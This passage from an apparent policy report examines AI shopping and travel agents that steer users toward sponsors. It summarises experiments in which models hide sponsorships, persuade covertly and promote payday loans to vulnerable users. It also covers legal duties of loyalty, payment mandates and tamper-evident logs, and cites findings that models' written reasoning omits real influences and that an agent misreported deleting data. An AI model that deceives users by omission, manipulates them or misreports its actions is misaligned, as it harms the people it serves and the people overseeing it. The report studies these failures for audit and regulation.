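| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 38% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 94% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56% | 100% |

These numbers depend on the condition, so they can differ from others in the same paper. In the abstract, GPT-5.1 brings up the sponsored flight 94 percent of the time, as in the table, but the introduction gives 88 percent, its average over all conditions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the paper gives conflicting figures for the same condition, 56 percent in its table of results and 28 percent in the text.

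Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but the models misled travellers by omission. When they brought up the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21 percent of the time on average and the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsor less than the other models in the table. It always stated the price and, when reasoning, never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the traveller had chosen. However, it disclosed the sponsorship least often, so the traveller would almost never learn why it had mentioned another flight.

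These rates of concealment are less certain than they look, because another language model, GPT-4o, classified the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini labelled about a third as hiding sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model, labelled only 5 percent that way. In an early attempt, they also gave the judging model the private reasoning behind each reply. It counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as disclosure to the traveller, which lowered the measured rate of concealment to 3 percent.

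### Loans for people in trouble

Wu and colleagues also tested sponsors that the user might be better off without. They instructed each model to promote study services when this was necessary for the user's benefit, then gave it a maths problem it could solve itself. Every model tried to solve the problem. GPT-5.1 never mentioned a sponsor, but Grok 4.1 Fast added an advertisement 47 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 added one 25 percent of the time.

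The results were much worse when the instruction stayed the same but the sponsors were two payday lenders. Payday lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost, often to people with poor credit, who can end up borrowing again to repay the first loan. The users needed money for rent or for a younger brother's insulin, or had gambled away their savings. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, while the tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, did so at most 1 percent of the time.

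Maier and colleagues repeated the loan test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By their count, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. They counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also count. They estimate from 30 replies that this inflates the count by less than 2 percent. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if it contained no warnings, the true share of warnings could be close to 10 percent, though the promotion rates would still be very high.

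### Telling the model whom to serve

Wu and colleagues tested whether a firm instruction could counter a soft request to favour the sponsor. They kept the sponsorship request and added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. In other runs, the added sentence told the model to act only in the website's best interests, or to consider both equally.

Most models moved in the intended direction, but many stopped well short of serving only the customer. With almost any of these sentences added, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more, often over 90 percent of the time, even when the sentence told them to serve only the customer. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsor much less, whichever side the sentence named. Neither pattern seems to reflect a judgement about whose interests should count. When Maier and colleagues ran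 the same test on GPT-4o, the instruction to serve only the customer cut sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent.

They also had the traveller give the instruction, which the original study had not tried. They added one of four short sentences to her message and left the deployer's instructions unchanged.

| What the traveller asks for | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
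| Nothing extra | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for a comparison table would be the most effective remedy they measured. But the sentence that worked best also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well on its own. They never tested the table without the rule, so their title overstates what they showed about the table. The rule works because it removes most of the model's discretion, which is possible when two flights differ mainly in price. A buyer who wants the best television has no such rule to give. The model was also shown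 both flights, whereas a real agent might leave the cheaper one out of its table.

For similar reasons, the experiment does not show that travellers can control an agent better than its deployer can. The traveller told the agent which flight to choose, whereas the deployer told it only whose interests to serve. A deployer that wanted honest recommendations could delete the line about sponsors.

These models usually dropped the sponsor once the user objected, but that helps only a user who suspects a problem and knows what to ask for. Maier and colleagues argue that neither informing users better nor price-comparison sites would protect payday-loan borrowers, because someone who needs money today cannot shop around. This is untested, because they did not try their four sentences on the loan prompts. They see safety training by developers as the only remaining protection.

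### Whether the models only obeyed

A natural objection to all these experiments is that the researchers mislabelled obedience as disloyalty, since the models did what the deployer told them to do. For example, a booking site asked its assistant to favour certain airlines, and the assistant did so.

Wu and colleagues reply that their instructions encouraged the models to recommend sponsors but did not require it, so a model that recommended the cheaper flight was not disobeying, and its choice reflects its own default. The different results for different models support this, because an instruction with only one reasonable reading would be unlikely to produce 83 percent from one leading model and 28 percent from another. But "Please prioritize" is also how a polite manager gives an order, and an employee would be expected to follow it. In Li's test of slanted questions, merely telling a model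 that the platform would benefit from one product changed no choices, which suggests that the request itself accounts for much of the models' preference for sponsors.

The model's role also matters. In the flight experiment, it was a website's assistant, much like a shop's salesperson. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty to the people they represent, includes a case where an agent writes to a rejected author for a programme committee chair. The chair has told it to mention only weaknesses in the paper's methods, not suspected plagiarism, and a loyal agent would comply. If the booking site is the model's only principal, a loyal model would likewise withhold information from the traveller when the site told it to. This defence is harder to apply to the Shell experiment, where the model was prompted to act in the customer's best interests.

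Obedience cannot explain everything. The travel assistants usually hid the sponsorship, though nobody had told them to. In the loan experiment, the model was instructed to promote the lenders only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that recommended a lender to a person who had just gambled away his savings either misjudged his interests or ignored that condition.

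Where the objection holds, the deployer is to blame, but the traveller is no safer. A deployer can steer more dependably with a model that carries out its wishes than with one that sometimes refuses, and GPT-4 served Shell more consistently than GPT-3.5 did.

Experiments without a disloyal instruction also suggest that models do not generally favour sponsors. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on product pages with randomly varied features and found that they were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" tag. Wadi and Ma's *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026) found that agents search more extensively than people do, and that a low position in a list hurts a product less. Agents were least likely to look at products in the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned little, so a deployer can reduce or increase this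 bias by changing how much computing it pays for. A seller who buys a label or a high position may therefore gain much less than one whose name appears in the agent's standing instructions.

### From the laboratory to real products

The experiments show that a short instruction can get many models to recommend a flight that costs twice as much as the other option, but they did not measure how many deployers give such instructions. The researchers wrote the prompts, invented the travellers and supplied both flights, and no one bought a ticket. A real booking site might also have software that checks the model's answers, or a business reason not to annoy its customers.

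*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) gives a reason to expect better conduct from general-purpose assistants, which may compare many brands for a buyer and have no reason to favour one merchant. A merchant that wants a salesperson should deploy a separate, openly commercial agent. This division of labour is sensible, but it may not last once sellers pay the assistant's deployer for recommendations.

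Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a deployed agent favours sponsors. According to *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel agents for commission steering, there is no public measurement of how much any deployed agent's recommendations help or harm its users. Companies have internal rules, but outsiders can't check them. Company experiments that compare two versions of a product usually count bookings, so a booking counts as a success even if the agent steered the traveller to an unsuitable flight because it pays a higher commission.

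The findings may also not apply to current models, because the commercial models in the flight experiment date from 2025 or earlier and their developers have since released newer ones. Larger and newer models treated travellers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in OpenAI's, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The most recent model that Maier and colleagues tested, a Qwen model from April 2026, recommended the sponsored flight 73 percent of the time. Deployers and consumer groups that want to know how a newer model behaves will have to test it with the instructions it will actually receive.

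## Legal duties of loyalty and disclosure

When a deployer finds that its agent favours sponsors, whether it fixes the problem depends partly on what the law requires of a company that acts for others. The law on human agents is much older and clearer than the law on software.

### What a human agent owes

Suppose the buyer had sent a man to shop instead of using software, and the man saw the item for $425, bought it elsewhere for $450 and kept a $6.75 commission from the second seller. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, lists the duties an American agent owes under the Restatement. The table applies the main duties to this man.

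| Duty | What the agent must do | The purchase at 450 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the principal | He broke it if the commission influenced his choice |
| No secret profit | Take no undisclosed commission | He broke it by keeping the 6.75 dollars |
| Disclosure | Tell the principal what she would want to know | He should have mentioned the cheaper offer and the commission |
| Care | Be as competent and diligent as similar agents | He may have broken it if he simply overlooked the cheaper offer |
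| Obedience | Stay within his authority and follow lawful instructions | He stayed under her limit of 500 dollars, which may not be enough |

The rule against secret profits is stricter than the definition of exploitation used so far, because it applies even if the buyer loses nothing. If the man had bought at 425 dollars and quietly taken a commission from that seller, he would not have exploited the buyer, but he would still owe her the commission. To recover it, she would not have to prove what a faithful agent would have bought. According to Cheong and colleagues, an agent who breaks his duties may have to give up his profit and also pay for the harm he caused.

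The spending limit doesn't settle whether he obeyed her. Desai and Riedl explain that an agent has authority to make a choice only if he reasonably believes that the principal would agree to it. An assistant sending an urgent document can reasonably believe this about an expensive courier, but it is harder to see why an agent would believe that a buyer would agree to pay 25 dollars extra for the same item on the same terms.

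An agent may act despite a conflict of interest if the principal consents. Under the Restatement, he must first deal fairly with her and tell her all the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement. Her consent must cover a specific transaction or a type of transaction she could expect. If he wants to serve the seller as well, both she and the seller must agree. The man could satisfy these rules by saying, "The other shop charges 425, but this one pays me 6.75." A line in the terms of service about possible payments from partners would not be nearly enough.

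### Which company could owe them

Since the law treats software as a tool, any duty of loyalty or disclosure has to fall on a company. The deployer is the obvious candidate. The developer often has no contract with the buyer and may not know which sellers pay the deployer, but if the agent's bias comes from training, the developer may be the only company that can remove it.

In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty on either company without new legislation. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and they argue that this means direct control over the agent's actions, which a shopper lacks. That may be too strict. Under the Restatement, as Desai and Riedl quote it, control means that the principal can assess the agent's work,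 give it instructions and end the relationship. A shopper can certainly do the last two. The company's terms of service might deny that any agency exists, but under the Restatement that denial does not settle the question. A buyer could therefore make a respectable case against the deployer, though she would be unwise to rely on winning.

Her duty to pay for the item is much clearer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by 49 American states, has rules for "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person's review. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a guide to the law on purchases by AI agents from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that such a program can probably bind its user to a contract. This holds even if the seller also uses a program and no human looks at the deal.

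The Act lets individuals cancel some transactions that result from an error, if they had no chance to prevent or correct it. Companies cannot remove this right through their terms of service. But the provision is meant for people who make a mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as a shopper who orders ten televisions instead of one. It fits poorly when a shopper's own agent deliberately picks the more expensive offer.

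Companies often add a confirmation screen to reduce the risk of cancelled purchases. If the screen shows only the 450-dollar offer, the buyer who presses "confirm" learns nothing about the cheaper one and makes her purchase harder to undo. The Act determines whether the seller can hold her to the contract, but not whether the deployer owed her loyalty, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as a matter of growing debate.

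### Schwab's automated adviser

In finance, a statute already settles that question. Charles Schwab, a large American broker, advertised its automated investment adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as free of advisory fees and hidden fees. The program kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank and lent out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

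A hypothetical client has 50,000 dollars, of which the program holds 5,000 in cash. If the bank lends at 3 percent and pays her 0.5 percent, Schwab makes 125 dollars a year from her account without charging her a fee. If a portfolio with less cash and the same risk would have earned her 150 dollars more, the advice has in effect cost her 150 dollars.

The United States Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three Schwab subsidiaries in June 2022. According to the SEC's summary of its order, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients between March 2015 and November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. It did not tell them that its own data showed the cash would lower their returns without lowering their risk under most market conditions. Gurbir Grewal, then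 the SEC's head of enforcement, said Schwab actually set the amount of cash according to how much money it wanted to make.

The subsidiaries agreed to pay 187 million dollars to harmed clients, made up of about 52 million in repaid gains and interest and a penalty of 135 million. Two of them also had to hire an independent consultant to review how they described and advertised the service. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, and Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* pointed out that, according to the order, the company had dealt with these matters years earlier. If the SEC was right, the case meets all four conditions for exploitation. The program had discretion over the cash, it used that discretion as it did because Schwab gained, the clients earned less, and they had not knowingly agreed.

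Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm that is paid for investment advice is a fiduciary of its clients, whether a person or a program produces the advice. The SEC therefore did not need to show that the program was anyone's agent or that clients controlled it. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the SEC could stop an adviser's deceptive practice without proving that the adviser intended to harm clients or that they lost money. But the Act covers only advice about securities, and no similar statute applies to a company whose agent chooses televisions, even if the company profits in much the same way.

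Clients who sued did worse. They claimed that the cash had cost them as much as 500 million dollars in missed gains, but a federal judge dismissed their class action the week before the settlement. InvestmentNews reported that she found a law restricting securities class actions prevented her from hearing the case, so she never ruled on whether Schwab had treated them fairly. The settlement money came through a regulator, which could demand internal analyses that no client could have seen.

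The SEC objected to what Schwab had failed to disclose and did not forbid automated advisers to hold cash. A fiduciary can often continue to act despite a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent, so it is important that the client understands the disclosure.

### A duty of loyalty for consumer agents

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the United States Congress to create a similar duty for companies that build or deploy agents for consumers. They propose four obligations:

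1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
2. Do not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

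The third obligation covers misuse of the customer's information, which a comparison of prices would not reveal. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches his duty even if the client loses nothing. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in 2025 and later made part of Alexa for Shopping, buys goods from other shops for customers while they stay in Amazon's app. Under the proposal, Amazon would need the customer's consent to use those purchases to study its competitors.

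The second obligation is weaker than a human agent's duty because it forbids only steering that does material harm. Companies could argue for years about whether 25 dollars on a 450-dollar purchase is material. The duty would apply only to tasks the user had delegated, an approach borrowed from American pension law, and would start with fields that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance. Travellers and television buyers might therefore have to wait some time for protection, even though the brief warns of a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper ones.

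A duty to serve the user's best interests could be very hard to enforce. The deployer can nearly always justify the offer it chose by pointing to something like faster delivery or better reviews, and a court would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, since users rarely notice steering and each loses little. They propose that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. That would help with accidents, but a company that steers its customers on purpose is unlikely to report itself.

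The old rule against secret profits handles this objection better than a general duty to serve the buyer's best interests. A court would only have to decide whether the deployer took a payment the buyer had not agreed to, not which television was best. It could then order the deployer to hand the money over. The rule would cover the purchase at 450 dollars, but it could not replace the second obligation because it would not cover a company that favours its own products without taking a commission.

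### Loyalty to several companies at once

Cheong and colleagues doubt that agency law can be applied to AI agents. Their main objection is that too many parties shape an agent's behaviour for it to be loyal to any one of them. The user also has no contract with most of these parties. Cheong and colleagues add that undivided loyalty to the user could be dangerous, because an agent that ignored its developer's safety rules would help her commit crimes.

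They also doubt that the software can do what the other duties require. In tests they cite, one agent told a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its working context. In another case, agents gave out 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. A duty of care is also hard to define, because courts judge a human broker by what competent brokers normally do, and software agents have no profession with comparable standards.

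These are good reasons not to trust an agent's loyalty, but weaker reasons against imposing a duty on the companies. A deployer that tells its agent to prefer sellers who pay commission has made its own decision, even if another company trained the model. Safety rules also don't conflict with the legal duty of loyalty, because a human agent is only required to follow lawful instructions and, as Cheong and colleagues themselves say, must refuse unlawful ones.

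Existing law also divides duties among several firms. Cheong and colleagues cite the Investment Advisers Act, which coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and the custodians who hold clients' assets. The SEC charged three Schwab companies in a single case.

Their objection is stronger when no single company both caused the bias and profited from it. A model may have picked up a preference for the first seller on a list during training, or an outside tool may have inserted a paid link without the deployer's knowledge. Cheong and colleagues suggest making companies liable for some harms without proof of fault, or presuming against the company that holds the evidence. They point to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which does both. But it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a buyer who merely paid too much.

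In the meantime, they want companies to state plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries and have no duty of loyalty, much as financial firms tell clients whether they act as fiduciaries or brokers. This would correct a false impression that the word "agent" encourages, but it would also give companies a disclaimer to cite in court. The disclosure is useful to a buyer only if she can find another agent that offers more loyalty than that.

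### Rules on paid recommendations

The rules that already apply to shopping agents come mostly from consumer law and rely heavily on disclosure. Britain's regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. In one example, a service's agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deal. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers.

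A British deployer that hid its commission on the 450-dollar offer would therefore take a considerable risk, because a company that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it indicates how the CMA is likely to use its powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

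Since May 2022, European Union law has required businesses that show consumers search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher position. Failing to do so is on a list of practices that are always unfair, so nobody has to prove that a particular consumer was misled. The Digital Markets Act also prohibits the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The disclosure rule suits consumers who search and read the results themselves. It is less clear what the rule requires of an agent that runs the search and reports a single purchase, since the buyer never sees a ranking.

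The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its endorsement guides call for the disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of a recommendation. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law and carry no penalties of their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should apply to agents in principle, but find it unclear how regulators would enforce them when an agent acts without involving the consumer. The FTC's AI cases in 2024 mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer".

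Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he proposed in June 2026, would go further. It would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents to benefit their provider to the detriment of the user. The forbidden conduct is close to this report's definition of exploitation, and a provider could not avoid the ban by using a label. In August, the bill was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects.

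### Whether disclosure protects buyers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much a warning and a label help. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. For each participant, the software treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

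The search page placed sponsored books near the top. One version of the chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, while the others had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of correct answers, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

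| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot made little difference until it was told to persuade, and even then most people did not notice. A warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

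This does not prove that labels are useless. On its own, the difference is consistent with a reduction of about 12 points or a very small increase. The two groups also took part in separate studies about three weeks apart, so they may have differed in other ways. But even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of the participants choosing sponsored books, more than twice the share on the search page.

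The conversations suggest why the label had so little effect. The persuading chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. These two behaviors predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise, but the experiment did not vary them separately, so it cannot show that they caused the choice. A reader who sees the label learns that someone paid to promote one book, but not that the chatbot's doubts about the other four come from the same payment. Sometimes the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

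A deployer that wants to avoid complaints might prefer the chatbot that hides its intent. It would lead people to choose fewer sponsored books than open persuasion would, but still nearly twice as many as the search page, and participants identified the promoted books about half as well.

In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled advertising more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and trusted the chatbot less. A deployer therefore has a reason to resist labels even if they hardly change what people buy. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether anyone made a worse purchase.

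Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much people valued their choices by offering them one dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people.

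That reading is reasonable, but a reader's conviction is a poor measure of her welfare. A chatbot's praise can make her overvalue a book, and she would then turn down the dollar to keep a book she won't enjoy. The offer also doesn't distinguish a book worth two dollars to her from one worth seven, because she would keep either. Participants did not pay for the books, so nobody was overcharged. Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, they were on average no worse than the rest. The experiment shows that a company can redirect choices without most people noticing, but it does not show that readers ended up with worse books.

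Real sponsors are not chosen at random. A seller that pays a commission has to recover it somehow, and raising the price is an obvious way. Salvi and colleagues also studied people who made the final choice themselves, whereas a buyer who has told her agent to complete the purchase may not see the label until the item has arrived, if at all.

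## Records that let the client check what the agent did

A record can still help a buyer who didn't see a label in time. It stores the agent's instructions, the offers the agent saw, the choice it made and the payments that followed, so that someone can check them later.

In 2007, Fasli called for systematic logging of agents' transactions because a supplier might deny receiving an order from a manufacturer's agent, or an agent might disappear along with the only records of its trades. But the woman whose agent paid $450 for an item on sale at $425 has no dispute with the seller, which delivered what it promised. She needs evidence about her own agent, and the usual records of online trade contain very little of it.

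### Receipts and signed mandates

A receipt proves that the client paid a certain shop 450 dollars on a certain day. It would show that the purchase was a bad one only if she already knew the other shop's price.

A signed mandate also proves what the client allowed. The signer's software combines a document with a secret key to produce a long number, called a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key for that exact document. If someone later changes 450 to 425 in the document, the check fails.

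Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses such signatures to control purchases by software. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a "credential provider" that supplies the means of payment, and a "trusted surface", the screen where the user gives consent. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, not a language model. One company may play several or all of these roles. When the buyer is away, a purchase goes as follows.

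1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, with limits such as a maximum of 500 dollars. The buyer approves them on the trusted surface. They name the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
2. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout with the goods and the price.
3. The agent draws up closed mandates for that particular checkout and signs them with its own key.
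4. The merchant's software checks the checkout mandate against the checkout it issued and against the buyer's limits. The credential provider checks the payment mandate before it releases the means of payment.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return receipts. The agent may not present another open mandate unless the previous attempt ended in a rejection.

If the buyer is present, she sees the finished checkout and signs it herself.

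The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and these checks stop an agent from exceeding its limit or altering a price. They would not expose the purchase at 450 dollars, because the price is below the 500-dollar limit and every signature is genuine. According to a summary by the company Eco, an open payment mandate can set a budget, a range of amounts, permitted payees and dates. None of these limits depends on other shops' prices. The protocol does not cover product search, so the mandates do not record the offers the agent passed over.

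### A log of the offers

A decision log would contain what the mandates leave out: every offer the agent saw, its full price with delivery, its commission, its rank and the final choice. If the log is true and complete, the client can see at once that the agent passed over an offer at 425 dollars for one at 450 with a commission of 6.75. The commission is the most important entry here because it provides evidence about the agent's conduct that the price alone does not, as the informativeness principle requires.

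Companies that deploy agents have their own reasons to keep logs. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that they record what an agent did, when and why, partly to win users' trust and partly to show that a user authorised the agent. To show authorisation, a company needs only the user's instruction and confirmation. A log kept to defend the company could therefore be long and accurate but useless to a user who wants to check what the agent did.

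Even a well-designed log is weak evidence if the deployer can edit it after a complaint. Hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number, called its hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from that entry and the previous hash, so it also depends on all earlier entries.

In a toy version simple enough to work by hand, you get each new hash by tripling the previous hash, adding the price in the new entry and keeping the last three digits.

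| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saw an offer at 425 dollars, no commission | 3 × 0 + 425 = 425 | 425 |
| 2 | Saw an offer at 450 dollars, commission 6.75 | 3 × 425 + 450 = 1,725 | 725 |
| 3 | Bought at 450 dollars | 3 × 725 + 450 = 2,625 | 625 |

The deployer sends the buyer the last hash, 625, with her receipt. A month later she complains, and the deployer changes the first price to 475 to make it look as if its agent spent less. The first hash becomes 475, which no longer fits the second entry, but the deployer can recompute the second and third hashes as 875 and 075. The altered log is then consistent, but its last hash is 075 and the buyer's copy is 625. Without a copy of the last hash outside the deployer's control, nobody could tell that the chain had changed.

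A forger could easily defeat the toy rule by raising the first price by 50 dollars and lowering the second by 150, because the chain would still end in 625. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

These measures protect a log entry only after it is written. If the agent recorded a false price of 475 dollars for the cheaper offer, the chain would preserve it as securely as a true one.

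### Offers that never reached the log

Leaving an offer out is safer for a dishonest deployer than misstating it. If the agent never logs the offer at 425 dollars, the chain has two entries, with hashes of 450 and 800, and passes every check. Numbering the entries would not help, because the missing offer never had a number. The buyer sees one offer and one purchase, exactly as she would if the cheaper shop had blocked the agent or its page had failed to load.

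The seller may also have a copy of the offer, though. Sellers in Google's system already sign what they send at checkout. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, which works with the payment protocol, the platform's signature also covers the seller's (UCP, 2026). Sellers could sign ordinary offers in the same way, including the price, the time and a request number, and keep copies. If the cheaper shop had a signed offer for 425 dollars that was missing from the agent's log, an auditor would know the log was incomplete.

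A resentful seller might invent such an offer afterwards. To prevent this, the agent could sign an acknowledgement of each offer, or the seller could immediately file a hash of the offer with a third party. The second method works better against a deployer that wants to hide offers, because its agent could refuse to sign.

Cross-checking fails if the agent never asked the cheaper shop for a price, because then no signed offer exists. The deployer would have to commit beforehand to a rule that covers which shops the agent asks as well as how it ranks their offers. It might promise to ask twelve named shops, drop any seller rated below four stars, and choose the lowest total price for delivery by Friday. An auditor would then expect twelve log entries, including failed requests, and would notice if a shop were missing. The auditor could also apply the rule to the logged offers and check that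 it selects the one at 425 dollars. A deployer that doesn't want rivals to copy its rule can publish only a hash of the rule and show an auditor the text later.

The payment protocol AP2 lets developers define new limits for a mandate as long as they specify how to evaluate them. One such limit could require the agent to present several signed offers and buy the cheapest.

A fixed rule works well for choosing between identical goods, but not for choosing "the best television". If a language model weighs picture quality against price, an auditor cannot check the decision by recalculating it.

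### The reasons a model gives

A deployer could try to close that gap by having the model write down its reasons. Many models already produce a chain of reasoning before they answer, and storing it is cheap.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested how complete such reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result shows that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer.

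Wang's experiment with pairs of tools supports the same conclusion. When a model favoured the first of two identical listings, any explanation based on the tool's quality would have been wrong.

Private reasoning can still contain more than the customer reads. In Maier and colleagues' flight test, it mentioned sponsorships that the replies to travellers left out. Because stored reasoning may be biased towards the deployer, an auditor should treat any mention of the commission as good evidence against the deployer, but give little weight to praise for the seller's delivery times.

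### Running the request again

An auditor who can't rely on the model's reasons can change the commission and watch what happens. Suppose a tester sends an agent 100 requests while some sellers pay commission, and it picks their offers 60 times. With the commissions switched off, it picks the same sellers' offers in 35 out of another 100 requests. The difference is 25 percentage points. Some difference could arise by chance, so the tester calculates the standard error:

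√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.068.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, in each direction, so the plausible range runs from 12 to 38 points. If the tester assigned requests to the two conditions at random and changed nothing else, the commissions caused the difference.

This is evidence about the agent's policy. If each diverted purchase costs the buyer 25 dollars, customers lose an average of 6.25 dollars across all purchases, and a regulator could base a general refund on that figure. The test cannot show whether the commission affected a particular purchase. The agent would have chosen roughly 35 of the 60 sponsored offers anyway, perhaps because they were better. Assuming that commissions never push a purchase away from a sponsor, the commission changed the agent's choice in about 25 of the 60 cases, or 42 percent. A buyer who had to prove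 that the commission more likely than not changed her own purchase would narrowly fail.

To learn more about her purchase, the tester needs the pages the agent saw that day, the version of the model and the deployer's standing instructions. With these, she can replay the purchase many times. If the agent paid 450 dollars in 95 of 100 replays with the commission and 5 of 100 without it, there would be little doubt that the commission had influenced the choice. But a replay has the same weakness as the log. If the saved pages don't include the cheaper offer, every replay will end at 450 dollars.

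Small biases take many more requests to find. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 40 percent, the tester would need almost 1,500 requests in each condition. Outsiders also can't switch off a deployer's commissions, so they need its cooperation or a regulator's order. The deployer could include a hash of its standing instructions in every log entry. An auditor could then confirm that the test and the customers' purchases ran on the same instructions, and a deployer that behaved well only for testers would have to falsify its log to hide it.

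### Auctions in which only the auctioneer sees the bids

An agent that alone sees every offer is in much the same position as an auctioneer who alone sees every bid. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) asked which auctions give such an auctioneer no reason to cheat. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe for her if everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning that he could have seen the same thing in an honest auction. An auction is credible if no safe deviation is better for the auctioneer than following the rules.

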